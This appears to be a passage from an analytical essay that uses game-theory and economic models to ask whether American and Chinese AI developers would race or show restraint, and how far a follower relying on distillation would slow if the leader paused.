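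A firm that quits these races earns nothing, because it has no other market to enter. Suppose it could instead make a profit of 1 by selling a simpler, cheaper product in a second market. A follower two steps behind would switch to that market, since it gets at most 0 from racing, and a profit much smaller than 1 would be enough to make it switch. It would do this even if it wanted the prize as much as the leader does. This could explain the division between expensive American AI models and cheap Chinese ones without assuming that the two sides ever wanted different things.

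The rest of the prediction fits less well. The American companies haven't slowed down, but they are nearly level with each other, and the models predict that level firms keep racing. It's harder to explain why Moonshot trained a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, or why DeepSeek built the largest models it could, since a discouraged follower would do neither. Perhaps these companies think they can still leapfrog the leaders, or perhaps large models help them sell small ones. Fudenberg and colleagues assume in their first model that a firm that stops can't come back, and they note that its position could only get worse while it was out. But a company selling cheap models keeps earning money and gaining experience, so it may be able to return.

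In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) added uncertainty about research outcomes and got a less drastic result. The leader makes more effort than the follower, and efforts increase as the gap closes. This pattern is closer to what American and Chinese companies do, although export controls would also limit the follower's effort, whatever it decided.

### What each side knows about its rival

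Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues extended this model to include luck, which matters less as a number they call decisiveness, m, increases. A team whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55 percent of the time when m is 1, 77 percent when m is 6 and 98 percent when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety work approaches the earlier answer, Δ/W.

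When decisiveness is low, cutting corners hardly improves a side's chances, so both sides work carefully. Emery-Xu and colleagues see this in the early history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments understood much better what building a bomb would require. The United States then spent heavily to build one quickly and later went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

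Decisiveness also determines whether secrecy makes a race safer. With public information, a follower that sees it is far behind stops taking risks, but rivals that see they are close take more. In the main simulation, where W is 0.9, these effects balance when m is about 6. Public information is more dangerous than secrecy above that value and less dangerous below it. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the pattern with four cases, rating each by how much risk was taken by the side that was behind or thought it was.

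| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities secret** | Low: South Africa's nuclear program | High: American long-range missiles |
| **Capabilities public** | High: the space race after Sputnik | Low: non-nuclear states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

These cases illustrate the model better than they test it, because they were chosen to fit it. The large gap in the missile race existed only in American estimates. Countries that don't develop nuclear weapons also have reasons other than being behind, including fear of punishment.

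AI falls between the two rows. Anyone can test a released model, but what a company is training now is mostly secret. Amodei's first step, permanent access for outside evaluators, could make capabilities more visible if the evaluators published what they saw. In this model, that would calm a follower who is far behind, but it could also alarm a company that had not realized how close its rival was. The alarm would matter most if decisiveness is high, which Emery-Xu and colleagues expect when a new technology is a further version of an existing one. That describes most new AI models fairly well. Evaluators could avoid much of the problem by reporting on a company's safety work without saying how capable its unreleased models are.

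Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each side benefits less from its own safety work and does less of it. When winner and loser contribute equally to the risk, W is 0.9 and neither side knows its own or its rival's capability, both do 45 percent less safety work than they would if only the winner contributed to the risk. This version probably fits AI better, since a follower's system can do serious harm without being the best in the world.

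### Close rivals and bitter ones

In all four kinds of model, trouble is greatest when the sides are evenly matched. In Richardson's equations, that means they react to each other about equally strongly. When their sensitivities, k and l, are both 0.8, total spending is 10. When k is 1.4 and l is 0.2, the sensitivities have the same sum but total spending is 5. In the other models, evenly matched means similar in capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues' result holds only when both sides can see the capability gap.

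American companies are closer to each other in capability than the United States is to China, so these models imply that competition among those companies creates more of the danger than talk of a race with China suggests.

The models differ on the effect of a long lead. In Richardson's equations, a lead changes nothing by itself, since each side keeps reacting to the other's level. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader uses a long lead to increase safety. In patent race models, which don't include safety, the leader uses it to lower costs. A company that slows down because its nearest rival has given up might use the time for alignment research, but it might just save the money.

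The rule about close rivals can fail when the rivals are highly hostile. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, studied when countries deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up, which fits the rule. But as Emery-Xu and colleagues summarize the work, a larger gap lowers the risk only when hostility is low, and raises it when hostility is high. Export controls that hold China back would then make a disaster less likely only if neither government thinks the other's victory would be almost as bad as the disaster itself.

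## How does the game change when one side wants cheap models?

In the patent races, a follower gives up the frontier because winning would require spending more than the prize is worth. A follower might also want the frontier less than the leader does, which changes the game differently. The effect is easiest to see by starting with two rivals who want the frontier equally.

### When restraint answers restraint

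Suppose that a side that builds a decisive system alone either wins safely, which is worth V to it, or loses control of the system, which costs it C. The chance of losing control is q. If nobody builds, both sides get 0. Building alone is then worth

(1 − q)V − qC

which is positive only if q is below V/(V + C). Below that threshold, a side wants to build even if it is certain that its rival won't. Above it, the best response to restraint is restraint. If V is 1 and C is 9, the threshold is 10 percent.

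*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Ikaxas, 2026), a post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, derives this threshold in reply to people who think restraint can't work. One of them, Hunter Ash, had argued that AI is unlike nuclear weapons because a country can build a warhead without firing it, whereas switching on a superintelligence is already an attack, and a country that held back has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that the risk of doom would have to be "well north of 50%" before deterrence worked. By the formula, the threshold is 50 percent only if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent. Ikaxas points out that Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more.

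The formula doesn't include the harm of being beaten or the odds of winning, because it compares building alone with nobody building, and the side can't be beaten in either case. Ash's fear of losing is a strong reason to build, but only if the other side builds. If the risk q is the same however many sides build, then at any q below 100 percent, a side does best to build when its rival builds. Above the threshold, the game is therefore a stag hunt, and a mutual race remains one of its two equilibria. Katzke and Futerman (2025) reach a similar conclusion about superintelligence and call the game a trust dilemma.

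The weak point is that nobody can measure the ratio of C to V. A reader of the post objected that winning might mean control over enormous resources, and that a powerful person who expects AI to cure aging may gain a great deal personally. If catastrophe is only twice as bad as winning is good, the threshold rises to 33 percent.

### Models that find a prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) models a race between two countries in which AGI can't be prevented and one of them will build it. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that builds AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a probability x, less than one half, of coming first. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the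 added danger. Restraint here means keeping to the baseline pace, since both countries keep building in either case.

Accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and otherwise a coordination game with the same two equilibria as the stag hunt. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, accelerating is worth 2.4, so a country that puts the danger at 1 accelerates and one that puts it at 4 would rather not.

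The researchers then let AGI arrive at an unknown time. In each round it fails to arrive with probability p, and meanwhile both countries earn something from the AI they already have. Let r₀ be what a country earns per round when both keep to the baseline pace, and r₁ what it earns by accelerating alone. If each country sticks to one pace until AGI arrives, restraint is stable when

(1 − p)[(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < p(r₀ − r₁)

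Suppose the danger is 1 and each round lasts a year. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, a country's payoff from restraint has to be about 0.16 a year higher than its payoff from accelerating. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to be 1.4 higher. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier when AGI is probably far off.

That is true only if restraint earns more in the meantime. Suppose the danger is 4, but accelerating alone earns an extra 0.5 a year. Restraint then fails if the yearly chance of AGI is 10 percent and holds if it is 50 percent, because at 50 percent the catastrophe is closer and a company has fewer years to collect the extra earnings. American companies probably earn more by accelerating, since better models bring in money now. A company that depends on cheap models may earn more by restraint, because training a frontier model takes chips that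 it could use to serve customers.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons and preemptive strikes to the model worsens the outcome. Conditions for cooperation may appear once the model includes existential risks that accumulate.

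*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma from a different formula. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the rivalry between them. A country that pauses alone always loses security, so both race.

But the formula leaves out the danger from misaligned AI. Catalini and colleagues say that defeat is an immediate risk while misaligned AI is a later one, which is a reason to give catastrophe less weight but hardly a reason to ignore it. Suppose that a country's capability grows by 1 if it races and by 0.5 if it slows down. Racing then adds 0.5 to its security, whatever its rival does and whatever ψ is. A country would slow down if it expected the added danger from racing to reduce its security by more than 0.5. ψ affects only whether both countries would be better off if both slowed down.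 If ψ is 1.5, each gets −0.5 if both race and −0.25 if both slow down, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If ψ is 0.5, each gets 0.5 if both race and 0.25 if both slow down, so neither has any reason to want restraint.

### Why a larger catastrophe may not deter anyone

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, does include the catastrophe, and finds that its size makes no difference. In this model somebody is going to deploy AGI, and each side only chooses whether to go first. Going first costs I. If the system is safe, the first side gets most of the prize V and the second gets a share S. If it isn't, both lose C. Because both lose the same amount whoever deploys, C cancels out when a side compares going first with going second. It goes first as soon as

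V > I / ((1 − 2S)(1 − q))

With I at 0.1, S at 0, C at 9 and q at 10 percent, a side deploys if the prize is worth more than 0.11 to it. But unless the prize is worth more than 1.11, deploying leaves that side worse off than if nobody had deployed. Tan calls the range between those two values the "suicide region". It widens as C grows, because the upper limit rises and the lower one stays the same.

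This is closer to a description of the stag hunt's bad equilibrium than a refutation of the stag hunt. If I and S are both zero, the upper limit is the same threshold as before, q = V/(V + C). Inside the suicide region, both sides would prefer that nobody deploy, but each deploys because it assumes the other will. Tan makes this point in reply to Abraham and colleagues, whose model lets countries choose restraint at the outset, while the countries in Tan's model are already racing.

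The cancellation also depends on a second builder adding no risk. Ikaxas assumes this too, reasoning that the first superintelligence could stop any later one, but mentions in a comment that the game changes if the loser's system is also dangerous. Suppose each system has an independent chance q of causing a catastrophe, the sides are equally likely to win, and losing is as bad as winning is good. Then a side should hold back even while its rival builds if q is above V/C, which is about 11 percent when V is 1 and C is 9. The game remains a stag hunt only when q is between 10 and 11 percent. Above that range, restraint is the best choice whatever the other side does.

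The analogy in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) fits this case. Several cities are each hurrying to pull a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies get one, though nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Seeing other cities do this is a poor reason to want the biggest horse. People can race hard even when the game they are in doesn't reward racing.

### Giving each side its own stakes

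All of these calculations assume that both sides have the same payoffs. Abraham and colleagues list this among the limits of their model, and mention that the United States may focus more on developing frontier models and China more on spreading and using them.

The following numbers are only illustrative. A safe win is worth 1 to the leader but 0.2 to the follower, who mainly wants useful, inexpensive AI and can have that without a decisive system. A catastrophe is worth −9 to each. The leader's threshold is still 10 percent, but the follower's is 0.2/9.2, or about 2.2 percent.

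| Risk of catastrophe | Leader's expected gain from building alone | Follower's expected gain from building alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.90 | +0.11 |
| 5% | +0.50 | −0.26 |
| 15% | −0.50 | −1.18 |

At 1 percent, each side is tempted to build while the other holds back. At 5 percent only the leader is tempted, and at 15 percent neither is. In the 5 percent case, the obstacle to restraint is the leader's wish to build, which the follower can't remove by making promises or accepting inspections. In this middle range, the United States is the side with a reason to cheat on an agreement, though much of the American debate is about whether China would.

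This assumes that the follower fears a catastrophe about as much as the leader does. The threshold depends on the ratio of V to C, and a follower that puts C at only 1.8 has the same 10 percent threshold as the leader. If it puts C at 1, its threshold is almost 17 percent, and it becomes more tempted than the leader. Ikaxas notes that Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a recent speech, but admits that this is hard for an outsider to interpret. The follower's V is also uncertain. It may be low for a government that wants AI in its factories and high for the founder of DeepSeek, so the right number may depend on who decides how the chips are used. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), the thresholds also depend on the capability gap.

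### Whether the follower joins in

A follower that wouldn't build alone may build if the leader does, because it can now be beaten, but the threat of defeat isn't always enough to make it join. Suppose joining the race lowers the follower's payoff by 0.1 and gives it a 10 percent chance of winning. If winning is worth 0.2 and defeat is worth −0.5, winning is 0.7 better than losing. With a 5 percent risk of catastrophe whoever builds, the chance of winning adds 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.067, to the follower's expected payoff. That is less than the 0.1 it gives up by joining, so it stays out.

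The whole game looks like this if defeat would cost the leader 1. The leader's payoff comes first.

| | Follower stays out | Follower builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader holds back** | 0, 0 | −1.40, −0.36 |
| **Leader builds** | 0.50, −0.93 | 0.31, −0.96 |

The follower gets −0.36 by building alone, instead of −0.26, because it now pays the cost of joining. Whatever the other side does, the leader does better by building and the follower does better by staying out. So the leader builds, and the follower sells cheap models and ends up at −0.93. About half of that loss is the follower's share of the risk of catastrophe from the leader's building.

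Now suppose the follower expects defeat to mean subjugation, which it values at −2. Winning is then 2.2 better than losing, and joining is worth 0.21, so the follower joins. It does so to keep the leader from winning, since a safe win is still worth only 0.2 to it. The top row of the table stays the same, so the follower would still rather not build if the leader held back.

Even a frightened follower might stay out if joining made the race more dangerous. With these numbers, it would stay out if joining raised the risk from 5 to 7 percent.

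### "If we don't build it, they will"

In this example, the follower holds back if the leader does, whether or not the follower fears subjugation, so the familiar argument is false. If the follower does fear subjugation, it builds because the leader builds, which is nearly the reverse of the argument.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reach much the same view without a formal model in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They don't see China acting, at least in public, as though it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but they think it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. American talk of dominance probably matters, because a government that reads about plans for "global AI dominance" has some reason to put the harm from defeat nearer to 2 than to 0.5. In the earlier *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum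 (2025) argue that the case for racing assumes, among other things, that some other actor is racing or is likely to, and that without this assumption there is no urgent need to race.

People who make the argument often add that the rival would be more careless. Tan calls the effect of this belief the "saviour premium". If the leader thinks its own system has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 10 percent chance, going first is worth an extra 9 × 0.05, or 0.45, to the leader. The catastrophe no longer cancels out of the leader's decision, and the worse the leader thinks it would be, the more reason the leader has to build. This result is uncomfortable for safety-minded companies, several of which have justified their work in roughly these terms. But the premium exists only if the rival would otherwise build, so the leader does not need to forestall a follower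 that expects to lose by building alone.

The best defense of the argument is that neither side knows enough about the other. A follower may suspect that the leader is building in secret. But in the example, a follower that fears subjugation should join only if it is at least 77 percent sure the leader is building, because it would lose much more by building alone than it would gain by joining a real race late. A mistake about V matters more. If a safe win is worth 1 to the follower rather than 0.2, the follower gains 0.4 by building alone, after subtracting what it loses by joining, and "they will" becomes correct.

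### The contest over users

The leader and the follower also compete for customers. RAND (2026) describes the rivalry between countries as five separate races, including one to develop AGI and another to adopt AI throughout the economy. Restraint at the frontier barely hurts the follower in the adoption race. The follower can keep selling its existing models, and a limit set at the current frontier wouldn't bind it until it had caught up. The leader gives up more, because its customers are unlikely to keep paying much higher prices once cheaper models are equally good. A pause that applies the same rule to both sides can therefore be much easier for the follower to accept than for the leader.

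As in the patent races, a second market also makes the frontier less attractive. If training a frontier model would cost the follower 0.15 in lost sales, joining costs 0.25 in all. Joining was worth only 0.21 to the follower that feared subjugation, so even that follower stays out.

A follower can also make losing less bad by selling cheap versions of whatever the leader invents. It then gets part of the prize without coming first, which means a higher S in Tan's model. If S rises from 0 to 0.4, the threshold at which a side rushes to deploy rises from 0.11 to 0.56. Tan expects S to be close to zero for AGI because the winner would dominate every field. That may be true of military power, but in the market for AI models, the side that is behind already handles a large share of the work.

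An agreement that covered adoption would reverse the unequal burden. A ban on publishing the weights of capable models, or a requirement for expensive safety tests before every release, would mainly hurt the follower's business. It would have much less effect on American companies that sell closed models at high prices.

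## If the leader slows down, will the follower slow down too?

In the games so far, the follower chooses how fast to go. But a company's speed also depends on what it can learn from others, and Chinese companies learn a lot from American ones. If American companies innovate less, Chinese companies may slow down whether they want to or not. Nobody has yet seen this happen, so every estimate of the effect rests on indirect evidence.

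### What a follower gains from being behind

ChinaTalk calls this kind of progress "drafting," because a cyclist riding close behind another faces less wind and can keep up with less effort. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese companies to a water-skier, who sometimes moves faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

Distillation is the most studied channel. A company collects a stronger model's answers to many questions, then trains its own model to answer the same way. American companies now use more than half their computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes. Copying the solutions takes much less computing power than finding them. One small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest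 model. Catching up with a frontier model takes far more data, and Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected over 180 million messages from its models in five months.

ChinaTalk lists several other ways that a leader's progress can help followers. A company that is a few months behind can use methods that the leader has already shown to work. It can buy the same training data and practice problems later, when they cost much less. Researchers publish and gossip, and spies may steal secrets or whole models. Even knowing that something is possible helps a follower. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months, although little information about it was public.

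*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists smuggled chips alongside distillation among the things China gets from the United States. But a smuggled chip works just as well after the leader has stopped, whereas distillation runs out of new material. Only dependence on help like distillation would make the follower slow when the leader does, so a large American contribution to Chinese AI doesn't by itself mean that China would slow down much. The question tilmanr and Schaeffer want answered is how large the gap would be during a slowdown, and today's gap isn't enough to answer it.

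### How far behind China is, and how far it would be alone

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The gap had been as short as four months and as long as 14. Other estimates are similar:

- The UK's AI Security Institute put the best Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind in July 2026, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, as NDTV reported.
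- A joint American and British assessment found Moonshot's Kimi K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to a discussion published by CFR, an American foreign policy think tank.
- The writer Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.
- Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that the gap may grow to nine months as limits on chips and distillation take effect.

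These figures mostly compare released models, and the leader's best models may not be among them. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published charts that included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model was well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic sold, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Chinese companies seem to release their models sooner after finishing them. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to the American lead, though this is a personal estimate.

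AI capabilities also advance more in a month than they used to. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, studied how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. As Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found capabilities advancing at about twice their rate before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If that holds for the whole frontier, a seven-month gap now represents about as much progress as a 14-month gap did then. China could stay the same number of months behind while its models fall further behind in capability.

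The best-known estimate of how far behind China would be without drafting comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, and ChinaTalk builds on it. IFP starts from the fact that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how capability has grown with computing power in the past, that advantage should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months. Using evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with small models, IFP estimates that distillation cuts that lead by 6.5 months.

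This leaves a gap of 6.5 months, close to what Epoch AI observes. The agreement is only partly reassuring, because if distillation alone explains the difference, either China's other ways of drafting hardly matter or the lead without drafting would be longer than 13 months. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole is worth a bit more than 6.5 months. Saif Khan, another researcher, told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation, but this is hardly an independent estimate, because Khan has also written for IFP.

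The result depends heavily on the computing advantage assumed. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so IFP's figures make each doubling worth 3.25 months. Wang puts US computing capacity at only about seven times China's, which would be worth nine months at the same rate. If the actual gap were seven months, drafting would explain only two. The two estimates don't contradict each other, because Wang's covers whole countries and IFP's covers the top companies. But a slowdown would be much riskier for the leader if drafting were worth two months than if it were worth six or seven.

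### A follower that is partly pulled along

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows why the source of the follower's speed matters. Suppose the leader normally moves at speed 1, which means one month of progress per month. Let G be the gap in months. The follower moves at speed

u + φG

where u is its speed on its own and φ is how much each month of gap adds through drafting. A larger gap helps the follower because it has more to copy. The gap changes at the rate

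dG/dt = leader's speed − u − φG

and settles at (leader's speed − u)/φ.

A *self-reliant* follower has u = 0.65 and φ = 0.05. A *dependent* follower has u = 0.3 and φ = 0.1. Both settle seven months behind a leader at normal speed, because 0.35/0.05 and 0.7/0.1 are both 7. Many people who argue against slowing down seem to have in mind a third kind, an *unaffected* follower that moves at speed 1 whatever the leader does. It would also stay seven months behind. All three fit today's gap equally well, but they react very differently when the leader slows down.

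| Follower | Leader stops | Leader slows to 0.5 | Leader slows to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected | Level after 7 months | Level after 14 months | Level after 35 months |
| Self-reliant | Level after 8.6 months | Level after 24 months | Gap settles at 3 months |
| Dependent | Level after 12 months | Gap settles at 2 months | Gap settles at 5 months |

If the leader stops, the follower slows as the gap closes and catches up after ln(1 + 7φ/u)/φ months. For the dependent follower, that is ln(1 + 0.7/0.3)/0.1, or about 12 months. Drafting delays catching up but can't prevent it, because any follower with some speed of its own eventually catches a leader that has stopped. A leader that only slows down can stay ahead indefinitely, as long as it moves faster than u.

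The leader would find it hard to learn from experience which kind of follower it faces. After a year at 0.8, it would be 4.6 months ahead of the unaffected follower, 5.2 ahead of the self-reliant one and 5.6 ahead of the dependent one. These differences of a few weeks would be too small to distinguish from ordinary errors in measuring the gap.

In this model, a short pause reduces the lead only slightly and temporarily. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would postpone training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If every American company stopped all development for six weeks, the gap would shrink from 7 months to about 5.6 with either drafting follower. Once they resumed, it would grow back toward 7, recovering half the lost ground in about seven months against the dependent follower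 and 14 against the self-reliant one. Anthropic's delay is much more limited, since its smaller research projects continue and the delay doesn't bind any other company.

### Slowing by limiting chips or automated research

ChinaTalk examines two ways of slowing AI that affect the follower differently. One is to restrict the resources companies use to build AI, such as computing power or AI systems that do research. ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the American lead but not eliminate it.

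Each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power, so giving up a large share of that power would shorten the American lead by a smaller share. On IFP's figures, if American companies gave up half their computing power, their advantage would fall from 16-fold to 8-fold, and the lead it supports would fall from 13 months to 9.75. If they gave up three quarters, the lead would fall to 6.5 months. If distillation kept closing half of the remaining gap, China would be about five months behind after the smaller cut and three after the larger one. The larger cut would eliminate the lead only if distillation still saved China 6.5 months, which seems unlikely when there is less to copy.

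But the calculation assumes that computing power is a good guide to capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Kaplan wrote that recent growth in capabilities has come mostly from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more computing. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, fewer than outsiders had assumed. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish drew the same conclusion in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, and added that progress may speed up even if training runs don't get bigger, because AI now does more of the research into methods.

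This weakens IFP's estimate more than it weakens the case for American advantage. Companies need chips to run the experiments that lead to better methods, and ChinaTalk cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason to expect companies with few chips to find such methods faster. But a lead in methods is harder to keep than a lead in chips, because a single employee can leak a method, while a rival that learns about a data center still has to build its own. If the American lead consists mostly of methods, chips protect it less than a 16-fold advantage suggests, and the follower probably owes more of its progress to drafting.

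Kaplan's data also make it harder to decide what to limit. In late November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed a common limit on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before further training. A lower loss means a better model at that stage. Kaplan replied that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its loss, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for OpenAI's models:

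| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 is the more capable model. If the limit left reinforcement learning unrestricted, it would also work poorly against a follower that relies on copying the leader. Distillation is especially good at copying what a model learned through reinforcement learning, so the leader would keep producing what the follower can copy most easily.

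Limiting automated research would probably slow the leader more. According to METR, AI systems are probably responsible for most of the recent doubling in speed. Without them, the leader might slow to between half and three quarters of its present pace. At three quarters, its lead would settle at 2 months over the self-reliant follower and 4.5 months over the dependent one. At half, the self-reliant follower would catch up in two years.

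The danger is that the follower automates its own research while the leader slows down. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that MiniMax already describes one of its models as having helped with its own training. If automation doubled the dependent follower's own speed, from 0.3 to 0.6, the follower would catch up with a half-speed leader in about 21 months. Without automation, it would never catch up. Limiting automated research is therefore riskier than limiting chips, unless export controls also keep the follower from automating at scale.

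### Slowing by holding models back

Companies could instead keep developing at full speed but wait longer before releasing each model, to test it for safety. ChinaTalk doesn't count this as pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the companies, but considers it separately because American regulation seems to be heading that way. It expects the true gap between American and Chinese capabilities to hold, or even widen. If distillation is worth six months to China, and American companies delay each release by six months, China loses about six months of fresh material to distill.

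In the gap model, a follower that can draft only off released models moves at u + φ(G − D), where D is the extra delay before release. The gap then settles at 7 + D months. With a six-month delay, both drafting followers end up seven months behind the leader's released models, as before, and 13 months behind its internal ones.

Before that happens, the policy would seem to be failing badly. For the first six months the leader releases nothing new, and the followers gain on the models already on sale. By the end of that period the dependent follower is only 2.5 months behind the best released model, and the self-reliant one is 1.8 months behind. But they are 8.5 and 7.8 months behind the leader's unreleased models, which is further than before. Anyone who judged by public tests would conclude that the United States had almost lost its lead, even though the lead had grown.

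This favorable result depends on the follower having no access to the leader's work except through released models. Spies, gossip and employees who change jobs can carry methods out of a company long before it releases a model, and the more valuable an unreleased model is, the more reason someone has to steal it. Delaying release also doesn't limit what a model might do inside the company. Kaplan suggested that companies also wait before letting a new frontier model help build its successor. That would slow the leader itself, so its effect on the gap would be closer to that of a limit on automated research.

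### If copying gets harder

IFP based its estimate on a period when copying was fairly easy. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers collecting answers for training. Anthropic's early evidence suggests that distillers get 90 to 99 percent less data than before. At OpenAI, testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 percent of attempts and now do so in less than 1 percent.

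The effect on Chinese models will probably be smaller than those numbers. ChinaTalk describes a gray market of resellers who provide access to Claude through foreign servers, some of whom also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Hiding the reasoning also does little to protect programming skills, because when an American model edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer, the customer sees each action and can check whether the code works. China seems to have drafted off American models most in programming, which is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

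Suppose the new defenses halve φ anyway. Both drafting followers would then fall from 7 months behind toward 14, which is close to what IFP expects without distillation. If the leader stopped just after the defenses took effect, with the gap still at 7 months, the self-reliant follower would take 9.5 months to catch up instead of 8.6, and the dependent one 15.5 instead of 12. But protecting models from distillation doesn't change u, the slowest speed at which the leader can stay ahead forever. Export controls on chips do lower u, at least until China makes enough good chips of its own.

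The defenses could even raise u by giving Chinese companies more reason to build what they used to copy. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites one account that attributes the ban to fear of the White House, and another that reports Zhang's view that copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to overtake. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng similarly warned in 2024 that China would always be a follower if it didn't move from imitation to originality.

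If Chinese companies went from dependent to self-reliant while staying seven months behind, public tests would not reveal the shift, but a leader that stopped would keep its lead for 8.6 months instead of 12. The chip shortage slows such a shift, since original research needs more computing power than copying does. A former ByteDance researcher said the shortage was one reason some companies began to distill Claude. Still, anyone planning a slowdown should study how Chinese companies get their results at least as closely as how good those results are.

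### When use of AI improves AI

Existing models stay in use during a slowdown at the frontier, and that use may affect the race too. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models two economies, one ahead of the other in AI. It tracks the gaps between them in technology quality, adoption and hardware, and in some versions capital. In the model, better technology spreads more widely. Developers learn from wide use how to improve the technology, and the income from that use pays for more hardware, which allows still wider use.

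Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions and found two kinds of outcome. In some, imitation and slow investment erode the lead. In others, the feedback is strong enough that even a modest lead keeps growing until the follower can't catch up. Use and reinvestment alone can cause this, even without AI that improves itself.

To model this roughly, let the leader's speed in the gap model be 1 + ρG, so that each month of lead makes it faster by ρ. The gap now settles at (1 − u)/(φ − ρ), but only if imitation (φ), which narrows the gap, is stronger than feedback (ρ), which widens it. With ρ at 0.02, the self-reliant follower settles 11.7 months behind and the dependent one 8.75. With ρ at 0.05, the dependent follower settles 14 months behind, while the self-reliant one keeps falling further back.

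A leader could therefore slow work at the frontier and make up some of the lost ground by spending the freed resources on getting existing models into wider use. In IFP's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues similarly propose that, if pacing becomes necessary, companies should move resources from the riskiest research toward making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

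Feedback could also help a follower with popular cheap models. If wide use added 0.1 to the self-reliant follower's own speed, a leader at 0.8 would end up only 1 month ahead instead of 3, and a leader at 0.7 would eventually lose its lead. But the popularity of Chinese models overstates this effect, because people who run an open-weight model on their own computers send its developer neither money nor data. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Feedback through income clearly favors the leader for now. It is harder to say whether feedback through data does too.

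Sytsma's model suggests that a follower gains most by acting while the economic gap is still small. A slowdown that kept the gap small would prolong that period, which gives the follower a reason to try harder during the slowdown. The model can't show whether slowing down is wise, because it assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly and that nobody loses control of it.

### How large a lead is enough

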